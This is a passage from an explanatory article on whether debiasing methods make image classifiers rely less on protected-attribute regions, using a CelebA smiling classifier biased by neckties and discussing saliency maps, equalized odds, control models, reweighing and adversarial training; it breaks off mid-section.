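# Do debiasing methods make image models rely less on protected-attribute regions?

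## What the comparison is about

An image classifier learns to label pictures from examples that people have already labelled. Debiasing methods are meant to stop it from working better for some groups of people than for others. Researchers usually judge these methods by comparing error rates between groups. A method may also change which parts of a picture the label depends on, and some researchers now look for that change by comparing the classifier's heatmaps from before and after debiasing.

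In *Towards Fairness for the Right Reasons*, Sztukiewicz, Stępka and colleagues (2025) trained a classifier to decide whether the person in a photograph is smiling. Their training data came from CelebA, a widely used collection of celebrity faces, each with 40 yes-or-no labels such as "smiling" and "wearing necktie". They selectively discarded training photographs to set how strongly neckties and smiles were correlated. The resulting classifier gave weight to the necktie, although neckties have no bearing on smiling. They call this the vanilla model. It is trained end to end on the task without debiasing, and every debiased version is compared with it.

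### How a necktie becomes evidence of a smile

Ordinary training adjusts a network's weights to lower its average error on the training photographs. The objective doesn't require the network to use the mouth to detect a smile. If ties predict smiles in the training data, relying partly on ties lowers the error, so training will tend to make the network do so.

Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020), in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, call a rule of this kind a shortcut. Their best-known example is a classifier that recognises cows on grass but fails on cows at the beach, because grass had predicted "cow" well enough. In a toy version, they trained a small network to tell stars from moons in pictures where the stars were always at the top right or bottom left and the moons at the top left or bottom right. The network did very well on new pictures with the same layout, but when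 they moved the shapes around, its accuracy dropped to chance because it had learned position and ignored shape.

The toy example also shows why an ordinary test set cannot reveal which rule a model has learned. Shape, position and the number of white pixels (moons are smaller) all give the right answer on pictures drawn from the same source as the training set, so a model using any of the three would score well. Distinguishing between the rules requires pictures that break the correlation. Similarly, if ties and smiles still go together in the test set, the smiling classifier can score well by relying on the tie.

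Training may favour the tie even though the mouth is the better predictor. *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (2023) collects cases in which networks relied on one feature over another that was equally or even more predictive. Networks tend to favour features with a simple linear relation to the label over features that take more computation to extract. A tie is plausibly easier to extract than the mouth, because it is a dark strip in roughly the same place in every portrait.

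The concern with a model that relies on neckties is that it may be relying on gender. A protected attribute is a characteristic, such as gender or race, that should not drive the prediction. Removing it from the data does not keep it out of the model, because other features carry the same information. Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, call these "redundant encodings". A photograph has no gender column to delete, but it does contain proxies for gender. Kilbertus, Rojas-Carulla and colleagues (2017), in *Avoiding Discrimination through Causal Reasoning*, describe a proxy as a clearly defined, observable quantity that correlates with the protected attribute and that, in their view, should not affect the prediction. The necktie fits this description in CelebA, where wearing one correlates strongly with being labelled male.

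In the smiling experiment, Sztukiewicz and colleagues use neckties as a complete stand-in for gender. They treat "wearing necktie" as the protected attribute and compare people with ties to people without. This makes the experiment tractable because a tie, unlike gender, occupies a small patch of the picture. However, a result that is fair between those two groups is not necessarily fair between men and women.

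### Saliency and reliance

A saliency map gives every pixel a score that estimates how much it contributed to the model's output. The simplest method, described in the textbook *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026), computes the gradient of the class score with respect to each input pixel. If a pixel has a large gradient, a small change to it would change the score a lot. Other methods pass the score backwards through the network and give each pixel a positive or negative value, called its relevance. In the maps of Sztukiewicz and colleagues, red marks pixels that counted towards the correct answer and blue marks pixels that counted against it, so a necktie marked in blue still affected the output.

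Such a map shows which region of an image affects the model's output, but not which feature of that region does. *xAI-CV* (2025), an overview of explanation methods for vision models, notes that a highlighted patch on a bird could mean "beak" or merely "bright area". Likewise, a highlighted area below a person's chin might reflect the tie, the collar, or the contrast between a dark suit and a white shirt.

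Reliance is the thing one would like the map to measure: how much the output would change if the content of the region changed. It is a claim about an intervention, and in principle one can test it directly. Denton, Hutchinson and colleagues (2019), in *Image Counterfactual Sensitivity Analysis for Detecting Unintended Bias*, did so for another CelebA smiling classifier. They trained a generator of realistic faces and found directions in its internal code that added or removed one characteristic, such as heavy makeup or a beard. Then they measured the average change in the smiling score,

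$$S = \mathbb{E}\,[\,f(x') - f(x)\,],$$

where $x$ is a generated face, $x'$ is the same face after the edit and $f$ is the classifier's score. If the mouth stays the same and $S$ is far from zero, the score depends on something it shouldn't. The difficulty lies in editing only one thing. Adding makeup sometimes changed the hair as well, so part of the measured effect could belong to the hair.

### Two measures of fair output

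The usual yardstick in these comparisons comes from equalized odds, a criterion that Hardt and colleagues introduced. A classifier satisfies it if, among people with the same true label, its predictions are independent of group membership. For a yes-or-no task that comes down to two equalities. The true positive rate (TPR, the share of smiling people whom the classifier labels as smiling) must match across groups, and so must the false positive rate (FPR, the share of unsmiling people whom it labels as smiling). The equalized-odds gap is the larger of the two departures:

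$$\text{gap} = \max\big(\,|TPR_1 - TPR_0|,\; |FPR_1 - FPR_0|\,\big).$$

Zero is best. Denton and colleagues published error rates for their smiling classifier that make a convenient worked example.

| CelebA label | Accuracy | True positive rate | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not male | 90.0% | 95.0% | 16.5% |
| Male | 88.4% | 88.8% | 11.9% |
| Difference (points) | 1.6 | 6.2 | 4.6 |

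The gap is 6.2 points. The two groups' accuracies differ by much less, because the classifier missed more smiles among men and falsely detected more smiles among everyone else.

Worst-group accuracy is a model's accuracy in the group where it does worst, after the test set is split by label and attribute together. The running example has four such groups (smiling with a tie, smiling without, and so on). In *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) trained an ordinary classifier on CelebA to tell blond hair from dark, with gender as the correlated attribute. Its accuracy was 94.8% on average and 41.1% in its worst group. Blond men made up 1,387 of the 162,770 training photographs, so a model can fail on most of them while barely lowering its average accuracy.

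Debiasing methods aim to improve numbers like these. A post-hoc method adjusts a trained model's weights or the way its scores become decisions. *DetoxAI* (Stępka, Sztukiewicz and colleagues, 2025) provides a toolkit of post-hoc methods for image classifiers, which the necktie experiment uses. A training-time method changes the data, the weighting of examples or the loss while the model first learns the task.

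### Fair, encoded, used

People who say that a classifier "is biased by gender" may mean that its outputs are unfair across groups, that it encodes gender internally, or that its output depends on gender. Evidence for one of these claims is often cited as evidence for another, but in practice one can be true of a classifier when another is false.

The equalized-odds gap bears only on the outputs. Hardt and colleagues call their criterion "oblivious", because it looks at the joint statistics of prediction, true label and attribute, and at nothing inside the model. They constructed two scenarios with identical statistics and intuitively different verdicts on fairness. Kilbertus and colleagues turned this into a theorem: in general no criterion that rests on observed statistics alone can determine whether a protected attribute influences a predictor along a path we would object to. Their own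 condition for the absence of proxy discrimination is about intervention. The distribution of the prediction must stay the same whatever value one forces the proxy to take:

$$P(R \mid do(P = p)) = P(R \mid do(P = p')) \quad \text{for all } p, p'.$$

Here $R$ is the prediction, $P$ is the proxy, and $do$ means setting the value by hand rather than selecting people who already have it. For the smiling classifier, this means putting a tie on everyone, then taking it off everyone, and checking whether the predictions change.

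Encoding is a property of the model's internal activations. Parikh, Petersen and colleagues (2026), in *Is invariance all you need for algorithmic fairness?*, count an attribute as encoded if it can be decoded from those activations better than chance, and note that this does not show that the model uses it. The common test is to freeze a trained network, replace its last layer, and train the new layer to predict the attribute. Glocker, Jones and colleagues (2021), in *Algorithmic encoding of protected characteristics in image-based models for disease detection*, explain why success on this test is weak evidence that the model uses the attribute. Suppose a network sorts objects by colour, and its internal features also happen to separate them by shape. A new last layer will then classify shape perfectly, even though the original last layer weighted those features so that shape had no effect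 on the output. An attribute must therefore be decodable for the model to use it, but decodability does not establish use.

*What is Proxy Discrimination?* (Tschantz, 2022) makes the same distinction for proxies. A feature has the capacity to stand in for an attribute when the two correlate, but it is used as a proxy only if its value also helps cause the output. A necktie in CelebA has this capacity even if the classifier ignores it.

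The clearest evidence that a model can produce fair outputs while still using a protected attribute comes from Lohaus, Kleindessner and colleagues (2022), in *Are Two Heads the Same as One?*. They trained CelebA classifiers with a penalty that pushed towards demographic parity, meaning an equal rate of positive predictions in each group. In 71 of 72 pairings of task and protected attribute, a stronger penalty went with easier recovery of the attribute from the last layer. They then approximated each penalised network by a weighted sum of a task score and a gender score, and swapped each person's gender score for the typical score of the other group. For the fairest networks that labelled faces as "attractive", this changed up to 30% of decisions, whereas retraining with a different random seed changed about 7%. The swap acts on the approximation and only indirectly on the network itself.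 For smiling, where the penalty had barely narrowed the disparity, they found it hard to say whether the networks treated men and women differently. Still, the "attractive" result is hard to explain unless those networks equalised their rates that way.

A model can also become less sensitive to a protected attribute while the disparity between groups grows. Jung, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Do Counterfactually Fair Image Classifiers Satisfy Group Fairness?*, edited CelebA faces to change the visible signs of sex, such as facial hair and jawline, and measured how often a blond-hair classifier changed its answer. A training method that penalises such changes cut the rate from 10.3% to 2.5%, but the disparity in equalized odds rose from 47.1 to 51.0. Their explanation is that the edits did not alter hair length, which correlates with sex, so a model can stop depending on beards and still depend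 on hair length. Similarly, a classifier that no longer depends on neckties could still depend on lapels.

### Why dependence matters when the outputs are fair

Hardt and colleagues give serious reasons for examining only a model's outputs. Outsiders often have no access to the model, and going further requires causal assumptions or subjective judgements about which features are legitimate. Parikh and colleagues raise a related problem for medical images. Changing a patient's sex in an image may also change the anatomy and how a disease presents, so it is unclear what to hold fixed. These objections are much weaker when a smile classifier relies on a necktie, because a necktie is not part of a smile and can be painted out of the picture.

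There is a legal reason to look beyond outcomes. US law distinguishes disparate impact, where a neutral-looking practice harms one group, from disparate treatment, where people are treated differently because of their group. A 1991 amendment to Title VII, the federal employment discrimination statute, forbids using different cutoff scores by race or sex in employment tests, even as a remedy. Lohaus and colleagues argue that a network that infers gender and shifts its decisions accordingly is doing much the same thing, and would likely be unlawful in many settings even if its outcomes look equal across groups.

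The other reason is that a small gap on one test population may not stay small on another. Geirhos and colleagues describe a pneumonia classifier that had learned to recognise which hospital an X-ray came from, in part from a metal token on the scan, and performed surprisingly badly on scans from new hospitals. A smiling classifier whose errors balance out on celebrity portraits may still depend on neckties, and there is no guarantee that its errors will balance out on office photographs.

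### The question

The comparison is about whether the debiased model has lower saliency than the vanilla model in the same region around the necktie, on the same test photographs, and whether the equalized-odds gap also shrinks when saliency is lower. Sztukiewicz and colleagues examine this link in both directions. They test whether methods that target the fairness measure move saliency out of the region, and whether methods that target the model's internal representation of neckties improve the fairness measure.

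Neither part is about reliance, which is what most people want to know about. Papers often infer reliance directly from saliency maps. *FairNVT* (2026), which introduces a debiasing method for another kind of image model, shows heatmaps for a classifier that detects smiling. The warm areas are on the mouth and cheeks, and the paper presents this as evidence of reduced reliance on gender cues. But the maps were scaled separately for each image, so their colours show how saliency is spread within an image, but not whether the amount in any one region fell.

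## Choosing the image region and the model to compare against

To show that saliency fell in a region, researchers must first define the region and choose a model to compare against. A poor choice of either can create or hide a drop in saliency, even when the classifier depends on the protected attribute as much as before.

### Ways to draw the region

The simplest region is a rectangle in the same place in every picture. *Investigating the Relationship Between Debiasing and Artifact Removal Using Saliency Maps* (Sztukiewicz, Stępka and colleagues, 2025), another version of the necktie study, places one roughly where a tie would hang and restricts its measures to features that a rectangle can more or less enclose. A rectangle takes almost no work to define, and it suits CelebA, whose faces are centred and aligned. It also covers the right spot when a person wears no tie, which matters because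 the classifier can use a bare neck as evidence too. But it includes collars, lapels and skin along with the tie, and it can miss the tie when the person leans or turns. If a debiasing method moved a network's dependence from ties to lapels, the dependence measured within the rectangle might not fall.

A segmentation mask follows the outline of an object pixel by pixel. CelebAMask-HQ supplies such masks for 30,000 CelebA photographs, in 19 categories that include hair, nose and hats. *Attention IoU* (Serianni, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) used them to see which parts of the face CelebA classifiers weight most. It left out the masks for background, skin and clothing because they were too large and spread out. A necktie counts as clothing, so the running example would need new masks. A mask is also empty when the object is absent. Most people in the test photographs wore no glasses, so even the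 eyeglasses classifier had a low average overlap with the eyeglasses mask. A precise outline also helps little when the saliency map is coarse. *Attention IoU* had to shrink the masks to match its saliency maps, which had the resolution of the network's last convolutional layer (7 by 7 cells for a 224-pixel image).

Drawing masks by hand is slow. *From Hope to Safety* (Dreyer, Pahde and colleagues, 2023) avoids this for a CelebA hair-colour classifier that used collars to predict that hair was not blond. The method needs only a label for whether each photograph shows a collar. It uses those labels to compute a concept direction, which is a direction in the network's internal activations that represents the collar. It then traces the activation along that direction back to the pixels and keeps those above a threshold as the mask.

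A good mask requires a good direction, which a plausible heatmap does not guarantee. Dreyer and colleagues checked this on three other datasets, where they had inserted the artifact themselves and so knew the true direction. For one network, the usual regression-based methods gave directions with a cosine similarity to the true one below 0.6, against more than 0.9 for a simpler correlation-based method, even though the heatmaps looked equally sensible.

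The region can also come from a network's own map for the protected attribute. Serianni and colleagues made such maps with Grad-CAM, which weights the feature maps of the last convolutional layer by how strongly the output responds to each. They then compared the map for every CelebA label with the map for "Male", using a score that is 1 when two maps coincide and 0 when they don't overlap. This method requires a network with an output for the protected attribute, but no masks. The "Male" map was strongest over the eyes, eyebrows and mouth and slightly weaker over the nose and hair. This region is awkward for a smiling classifier because a good smile detector should depend on the mouth.

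Overlap between two such maps can also mislead. The eyeglasses map overlapped heavily with the "Male" map (0.86), although the network's predictions for the two labels correlated only weakly (0.26). Serianni and colleagues then trained separate networks on people with glasses and people without. For people with glasses, the "Male" map moved to the mouth, so the glasses and the gender cues had been different features in the same place. Debiasing may also change the network's map for the attribute, so the region should come from the vanilla model and stay fixed.

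De Coninck, Leroux and Simoens, in *Mitigating Bias Using Model-Agnostic Data Attribution*, looked for the attribute in the data instead. They trained a small network to guess a whole-image label, such as gender, from a single 32-by-32-pixel patch of a 128-by-128-pixel face image and the patch's position. Then they moved the patch through about 2,000 overlapping positions and recorded how uncertain the network was at each. A pixel's score is the average uncertainty over all patches that contain it.

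These scores are meaningful only if the network is calibrated, so that it is right about 70% of the time when it is 70% confident. De Coninck and colleagues found that confidence and accuracy differed by less than two percentage points on average for gender, race and age. The resulting region is the same for the vanilla and the debiased model, so the two can be compared directly. The method needs an extra network and about 2,000 classifications per image. It can miss cues that no single patch contains, such as the proportions of a face. It also marks where a classifier could find the attribute, which may not be where the classifier under study finds it.

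Ratz, Hu and Charpentier (2023), in *Fairness Explainability using Optimal Transport with Applications in Image Classification*, started from the unfairness of the scores. They first computed a fair version of each person's score. For a person in group $s$, they took the score's rank within that group, looked up the score that holds the same rank in every group, and averaged those scores by group size:

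$$f_{\text{fair}}(x,s) = \sum_{s'} p_{s'}\, Q_{s'}\big(F_s(f(x,s))\big).$$

Here $f$ is the original score, $p_{s'}$ is the share of group $s'$, $F_s$ turns a score into a rank within group $s$, and $Q_{s'}$ turns a rank back into a score within group $s'$. The transport is optimal in that it gives the groups identical score distributions while changing the scores as little as possible. The difference $|f_{\text{fair}} - f|$ is the size of the bias for a given picture. Ratz and colleagues labelled the pictures where this difference exceeded a threshold (they suggest the 75th percentile), refitted the network to predict that label, and ran Grad-CAM on the refitted network.

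Ratz and colleagues tried this on a classifier that detects beards. Its ordinary Grad-CAM map lay mostly where a beard would be and showed no obvious bias, yet the score distributions of men and women were almost completely separate (0.896 on a scale from 0 to 1). The bias map highlighted the hairline, hair and earrings but not the chin. The researchers take this as a sign of what caused the bias, which I think goes beyond the evidence. Nearly all beards in CelebA belong to men, so even a perfect beard detector would score the two groups very differently. The bias map also describes the refitted network, which could predict large corrections by recognising gender even if the original network did not. The method needs the protected attribute for every picture and a separate calibration set, and the threshold affects which regions it finds.

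### Attributes with no bounded region

Gender, race and age usually can't be outlined in an image the way a necktie can, because they show in many parts of a person at once. Photographs of different groups also differ in setting, framing and colour.

In *Gender Artifacts in Visual Datasets*, Meister, Zhao and colleagues (2022) measured how widespread gender cues are in COCO, a collection of photographs of everyday scenes. They trained classifiers to predict a photograph's gender label after removing different parts of the image. They report AUC, the chance that the classifier ranks a random picture from one group above a random picture from the other, so random guessing scores 50%.

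| What the classifier received | AUC |
|---|---|
| Whole picture | 93.4% |
| Person on a black background | 92.7% |
| Scene with the person's silhouette blacked out | 79.6% |
| List of objects in the picture | 75.4% |
| Silhouette alone | 74.8% |
| Scene with a black rectangle over the person | 70.8% |
| Positions of 17 body points | 64.8% |
| Average red, green and blue values | 58.0% |

Average colour probably helps predict gender because many pictures of men show grassy sports fields. Ties, skateboards and snowboards were among the ten objects that pointed most strongly to "male", so covering ties would remove only one of many cues. Even with ten object categories picked at random, the classifier reached 58.0%.

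Meister and colleagues also trained an existing debiasing method that erases the pixels most revealing of gender. Of the erased pixels, 76.8% were in the background. Random erasure would also mostly remove background, because a person filled only 13% to 18% of a picture on average. Still, a region drawn around the person would have missed about three-quarters of what the method removed.

Portraits leave less room for background cues, but the signs of gender are also spread across the face. De Coninck and colleagues show this with a patch classifier on aligned face photographs. Its average uncertainty for gender ranged from roughly 0.48 at the most informative positions to 0.62 at the least informative. Guessing between two equally common labels gives an uncertainty of $\ln 2$, or about 0.69, so even the least informative positions carried some information. For age, the average uncertainty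 varied proportionally less, from about 1.55 to 1.75.

Race in medical images is an extreme case of an attribute that is hard to confine to one region. Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues (2022), in *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging*, trained networks that predicted self-reported race from X-rays with an AUC between 0.91 and 0.99 on external datasets, a task that radiologists generally consider impossible. When they divided chest X-rays into a three-by-three grid, the networks still predicted race well with any one cell removed, and in most cases they did almost as well with a single cell as with the whole image. Covering the areas highlighted by saliency maps lowered the AUC but left it at 0.67 or above. Using those areas as the region for race would therefore miss much of the information about race.

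Hirota, Hachiuma and colleagues (2025) extended Meister and colleagues' approach to four image collections used to measure gender bias, in *Bias in Gender Bias Benchmarks*. With equal numbers of men and women, a list of the objects in a picture predicted gender with 71% to 81% accuracy. The background alone gave 58% to 66%, and colour alone 56% to 68%. They altered these features without changing the person's apparent gender, and measured bias in vision-language models, which answer questions about pictures or match pictures to text. Covering 10% of the objects changed one model's bias score by an average of 20% of its original value. Relative changes like this look large when the original score is small, although the researchers excluded scores near zero. They consider it infeasible to build a benchmark free of such features, and recommend publishing each bias score with a measure of how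 much it changes under such edits.

All this limits what a region-based comparison can show. If the saliency map gives less weight to the necktie area, the classifier may still rely on gender as much as before, because it may have shifted to the hair, the jaw or the background. A measure that compares the inside of the region with the outside would count that shift as an improvement. A bigger region doesn't solve the problem, because one large enough to include every visible sign of gender would also include the mouth.

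### The vanilla model and its control

In the necktie study, Sztukiewicz and colleagues started with ResNet-50, a standard image network already trained on other pictures. They trained it on the smiling task for one pass through the training set to produce the vanilla model. They then applied each debiasing method to this model, using a separate set of photographs. Starting the debiased models from the vanilla weights matters because two separately trained networks can be equally accurate and still have quite different maps.

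Watson, Awwad Shiekh Hasan and Al Moubayed (2021), in *Agree to Disagree*, put a number on this. They repeatedly trained networks of identical design, changing incidental settings such as the random seed or the order of the training data. Next, they trained a simple classifier to tell which of two networks an explanation came from. If that classifier has accuracy $M$, the consistency of the pair is

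$$C = 1 - 2\,|M - 0.5|,$$

which is 1 when the two networks' explanations are indistinguishable and 0 when the classifier always identifies the source. For four networks that read handwritten digits and differed only in their seeds, $M$ was between 0.97 and 0.98, so consistency was about 0.05. Watson and colleagues put the average for neural networks at about 33%.

Their test picks up small systematic differences, so it doesn't show how much the total saliency in one region varies from seed to seed. Measuring that variation requires repeating the whole comparison with several seeds. Serianni and colleagues trained 20 networks per setting on Waterbirds, a dataset of birds pasted onto land or water backgrounds. The overlap between the saliency map and the bird fell from 0.72 when the background was uninformative to 0.42 when it revealed the correct answer. The standard deviation between networks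 was only 0.02 to 0.03, so the drop is unlikely to be due to chance. The significance test in the necktie study is run across photographs, so it can show that two particular networks differ consistently from picture to picture, but not that another seed would give the same difference.

Even when both models start from the same weights and are trained with several seeds, the debiased model has usually had more training. Methods that adjust the weights often make further passes over new photographs, and any further training can shift saliency. This is a particular worry when the vanilla model was trained for only one pass and may still have been improving.

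The remedy is a control model. It is a copy of the vanilla model that gets the same extra photographs, the same number of steps, the same learning rate and the same frozen layers, but without the debiasing term. If $R$ is the average saliency in the region, then

$$R_{\text{vanilla}} - R_{\text{debiased}} = (R_{\text{vanilla}} - R_{\text{control}}) + (R_{\text{control}} - R_{\text{debiased}}).$$

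The difference between the vanilla model and the control is the effect of extra training, and the difference between the control and the debiased model is the effect of debiasing. Suppose saliency in the region is 0.20 for the vanilla model, 0.15 for the control and 0.14 for the debiased model. Saliency falls by 0.06 in total, but 0.05 of that comes from extra training and only 0.01 from debiasing. Without a control, an experimenter would see only the total and couldn't tell how much of it was due to debiasing. An experimenter could also miss a real effect without a control, because if extra training alone raises saliency, a debiasing method that counteracts the rise may leave saliency the same as in the vanilla model.

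Dreyer and colleagues used this control, fine-tuning every model, including the vanilla one, for ten passes. They also applied ordinary fine-tuning to a method that needs no training, so that it would be comparable with the rest. The necktie study describes no such control, and its vanilla model is the network before the extra training. Stefanowski (2026), a co-author of that study, writes in *Challenges in Evaluating Explanation Methods for Static and Evolving Data* that most of the methods eliminated the network's undesirable focus. But for the methods that retrain weights, the study's design can't separate the effect of debiasing from the effect of more training. Threshold adjustment doesn't have this problem because it leaves the weights, and therefore the map, unchanged.

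### A reference model trained without the bias

A control shows what the debiasing term added, but not how low saliency in the region should be. A model of the same design trained on data in which ties and smiles are uncorrelated gives a better target than zero, since even that model may assign some saliency to the tie pixels. In Waterbirds, for example, the networks trained with uninformative backgrounds had an overlap of 0.72 with the bird, so the target is 0.72. A debiasing method that raised a network's overlap from 0.42 to 0.60 would have closed 60% of the gap.

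Stefanowski describes changing the training data and retraining from scratch as resource-intensive, which is why the necktie study used post-hoc methods. An experimenter can often do it once, to get a model to compare against, but getting data without the bias is harder. De Coninck and colleagues trained gender classifiers on 3,000 men and 3,000 women, where 2,000 of the women and none of the men had a confounding trait such as blond hair. They compared these with classifiers trained on the same number of photographs with the trait balanced, though CelebA has so few blond men that the blond-hair set was only roughly balanced. On a balanced test set, the difference in accuracy between men and women shrank from 23–28 points to 5 for blond hair and from 21–23 to 10 for eyeglasses. For smiling, it was 12–19 points before and 13 after. They suspect that the remaining differences come from other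 CelebA traits, which they had not balanced.

Balancing labels can also leave the saliency map unchanged. Serianni and colleagues varied the correlation between "Male" and two hair labels by subsampling the training set. The overlap between the wavy hair map and the "Male" map changed with the correlation, but the overlap for blond hair hardly changed. They suggest that some unlabelled feature is correlated with both blond hair and gender. If so, a reference model trained on data balanced by blond hair and "Male" would still be biased, and a debiased model could match it and still have the same bias.

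### Setting the strength of the correlation

Experimenters control the strength of the bias by undersampling. They sort the photographs by attribute and task label together, then discard photographs from some of the four combinations until the correlation reaches the value they want. Sztukiewicz and colleagues express that value as $\phi$, a correlation coefficient for two yes-or-no variables. (The Matthews correlation coefficient that Serianni and colleagues use is the same quantity.) If $a$ is the share of photographs with a tie and a smile, $d$ the share with neither, $b$ the share with a tie only and $c$ the share with a smile only, then

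$$\phi = \frac{ad - bc}{\sqrt{(a+b)(c+d)(a+c)(b+d)}}.$$

Take a training set with these shares:

| | Smiling | Not smiling | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tie | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.50 |
| No tie | 0.10 | 0.40 | 0.50 |
| Total | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.00 |

The numerator is $0.40 \times 0.40 - 0.10 \times 0.10 = 0.15$ and the denominator is $\sqrt{0.5^4} = 0.25$, so $\phi = 0.6$. $\phi$ would be 0 if the four shares were equal and 1 if the two 0.10 cells were empty. De Coninck and colleagues' set of 6,000, in which 2,000 women and no men have the trait, has a $\phi$ of about 0.71.

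The sign of $\phi$ matters when reading a map, because a negative $\phi$ would mean that neckties tend to appear with unsmiling faces. Stefanowski reports that the models consistently misclassified people in neckties as not smiling, as one would expect from a negative correlation.

The rarest combination limits the size of an undersampled set. If only 1,000 photographs show a tie without a smile, a set with four equal cells can have at most 4,000. A set with the shares in the table, where that combination makes up 0.10 of the total, can have up to 10,000. A comparison across values of $\phi$ could therefore mix the effect of bias with the effect of less data. Serianni and colleagues avoided this by keeping the total constant.

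Sztukiewicz and colleagues kept the same $\phi$ in the training photographs and the separate debiasing set, reasoning that in practice both would come from the same source. They balanced the test set so that relying on a shortcut would lower the accuracy. A classifier that answers "smiling" whenever it finds a tie would be right 80% of the time on a test set with the shares above, but only 50% of the time on a balanced one.

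This classifier would show an equalized-odds gap on either test set, because the gap compares people who have the same true label. Balancing the test set makes the estimates more precise. Among 1,000 test photographs with the shares above, only 100 show a smile without a tie, and a true positive rate of 80% in that group has a standard error of 4 points. With 250 photographs per group, the standard error is 2.5 points. Balancing also keeps smiling people with ties and unsmiling people without them from dominating an average saliency map. But it removes only the correlation between ties and smiles. Ties are still correlated with men and with suits, so a difference between the tie and no-tie groups may come from either.

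## How each kind of debiasing method can change a saliency map

For a given photograph and explanation technique, a saliency map depends only on the computation that turns pixels into a score, so a debiasing method can change the map only by changing that computation. Such a change will usually alter the map somewhere, but whether it reduces saliency in regions linked to a protected attribute, such as a necktie, depends on what the method optimises.

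### Adjusting the threshold

A classifier's score becomes a yes or no when it passes a cut-off, or threshold. Hardt and colleagues correct a trained classifier at this last step. Their corrected classifier may use only the score and the protected attribute, and it never looks at the picture again. If $f(x)$ is the score and $a$ the person's group, the decision is "yes" when

$$f(x) > t_a,$$

with a separate threshold $t_a$ for each group.

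Each threshold gives a group one pair of true and false positive rates, and the pairs from all possible thresholds form a curve. Equalized odds requires the same pair for both groups, so one fixed threshold per group works only where the two curves meet. Elsewhere, the method gives at least one group two thresholds and decides at random when a score falls between them. Matching only the true positive rates requires no randomness.

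Threshold adjustment replaces the threshold $t$ with $t_a$ and leaves the score function $f$ unchanged. Any saliency map $M(f, x)$ computed from $f$ and an image $x$ is therefore the same before and after the adjustment.

The final decision, however, now uses the protected attribute directly. Suppose the threshold is 0.6 for people with ties and 0.5 for people without. Two people who both score 0.55 get different decisions only because one is wearing a tie. The system also needs the attribute for each new photograph. If a second classifier predicts it from the picture, the whole system depends on the tie pixels through that classifier, and a map of $f$ doesn't show this dependence.

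Group thresholds can also remove dependence on the attribute. Hardt and colleagues describe two scenarios with identical statistics in which the thresholds have opposite effects. In the first, the score is a legitimate feature plus the attribute, $X + A$. Thresholds of $t + A$ cancel the attribute, so the decision depends on $X$ alone. In the second, the score is a legitimate feature, such as wealth, that correlates with the attribute. The same thresholds add the attribute to a decision that had not used it directly, which Hardt and colleagues call "corrective discrimination". The thresholds leave the score's map unchanged in both scenarios, so the map doesn't show which effect they had.

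### Reweighing the examples

Reweighing, adversarial training, unlearning and separate group models all use a label for whether each person wears a tie. None of them uses a mask, so their objectives don't refer to any region of the image. They can change the saliency map only indirectly, by changing the network's outputs or internal features.

Reweighing changes how much each photograph counts in the training loss. Stanley, Souza and colleagues (2024), in *Towards objective and systematic evaluation of bias in artificial intelligence*, compared it with unlearning and group models on simulated brain scans. The standard weight for a photograph with attribute $a$ and label $y$ is

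$$w(a,y) = \frac{P(a)\,P(y)}{P(a,y)}.$$

The numerator is the share of such photographs expected if attribute and label were independent, and the denominator is their actual share. The weights for the earlier training set, with $\phi = 0.6$, are as follows.

| Photographs | Share | Weight | Weighted share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tie, smiling | 0.40 | 0.625 | 0.25 |
| Tie, not smiling | 0.10 | 2.5 | 0.25 |
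| No tie, smiling | 0.10 | 2.5 | 0.25 |
| No tie, not smiling | 0.40 | 0.625 | 0.25 |

After weighting, a network that guessed from the tie alone would be right half the time. Ties no longer help lower the loss, so saliency on them should fall.

The fall may be small, because reweighing removes the reward for using the tie but adds no penalty. If the network already fits nearly every training photograph, its losses are close to zero and multiplying them by 2.5 changes little. The weights also balance only ties against smiles, so if lapels predict smiles for some reason unconnected with ties, they will still do so after reweighing.

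### Adversarial training on the output

Zhang, Lemoine and Mitchell (2018), in *Mitigating Unwanted Biases with Adversarial Learning*, train two networks together. The predictor performs the task, which here is detecting smiles, and the adversary guesses the protected attribute from the predictor's output. For equalized odds, the adversary also receives the true label, so the predictor's output helps it only if that output contains information about the attribute that the label doesn't.

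If $L_P$ is the predictor's loss, $L_A$ the adversary's loss and $W$ the predictor's weights, each training step moves $W$ against the direction

$$\nabla_W L_P \;-\; \mathrm{proj}_{\nabla_W L_A} \nabla_W L_P \;-\; \alpha \nabla_W L_A.$$

The first term improves smile detection. The middle term removes the part of that update that lies along the adversary's gradient, since a step that improves smile detection might otherwise improve the adversary's predictions too. The last term, scaled by $\alpha$, makes the adversary's predictions worse.

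Zhang and colleagues prove that the predictor satisfies equalized odds if the best possible adversary gains nothing from seeing the predictor's output. They also prove that training reaches such a point, but only under convexity assumptions that they acknowledge most neural networks violate.

The adversary never sees the picture, so its loss depends on the predictor's weights only through the output $\hat y$. By the chain rule,

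$$\nabla_W L_A = \frac{\partial L_A}{\partial \hat y}\,\nabla_W \hat y.$$

Two predictors with identical outputs would therefore have the same adversarial loss, even if one used ties and the other used lapels. If the tie is the main source of group information in the output, the predictor can hinder the adversary by weakening the tie's effect. It can also hinder the adversary by using the tie in the opposite direction.

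Zhang and colleagues' own toy example does this. A coin flip $r$, equal to 0 or 1, is the protected attribute. It shifts a hidden quantity, and the predictor receives $r$ along with a noisy measurement $u$ of that quantity. The label depends on another noisy measurement of it. Ordinary training gave roughly $\sigma(0.7u + 0.7r)$, where $\sigma$ squashes its input into a probability. Adversarial training for equal positive rates gave

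$$\sigma(0.6u - 0.6r + 0.6).$$

On average, $u$ is 1 higher when $r$ is 1, and subtracting $r$ cancels the difference. The output is independent of the protected attribute only because the predictor uses that attribute.

A map of the size of each input's effect would change only slightly, from 0.7 to 0.6. A signed map would go from $+0.7$ to $-0.6$, which would appear as a large fall if signed values were averaged. A classifier for smiling could similarly subtract something for a tie to offset what it adds for a suit. Lohaus and colleagues' "attractive" classifiers, described earlier, seem to have equalised their rates in a similar way. So adversarial training may lower a network's saliency on the tie, or it may reverse the sign and leave the magnitude nearly the same.

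### Fine-tuning on an estimate of the bias

Zhang and colleagues designed their method for training a network from scratch. In *Intra-Processing Methods for Debiasing Neural Networks*, Savani, White and Govindarajulu (2020) adapted it to already trained networks, mainly by lowering the learning rate. They also proposed a different adversarial method, in which the second network, called a critic, estimates the bias directly.

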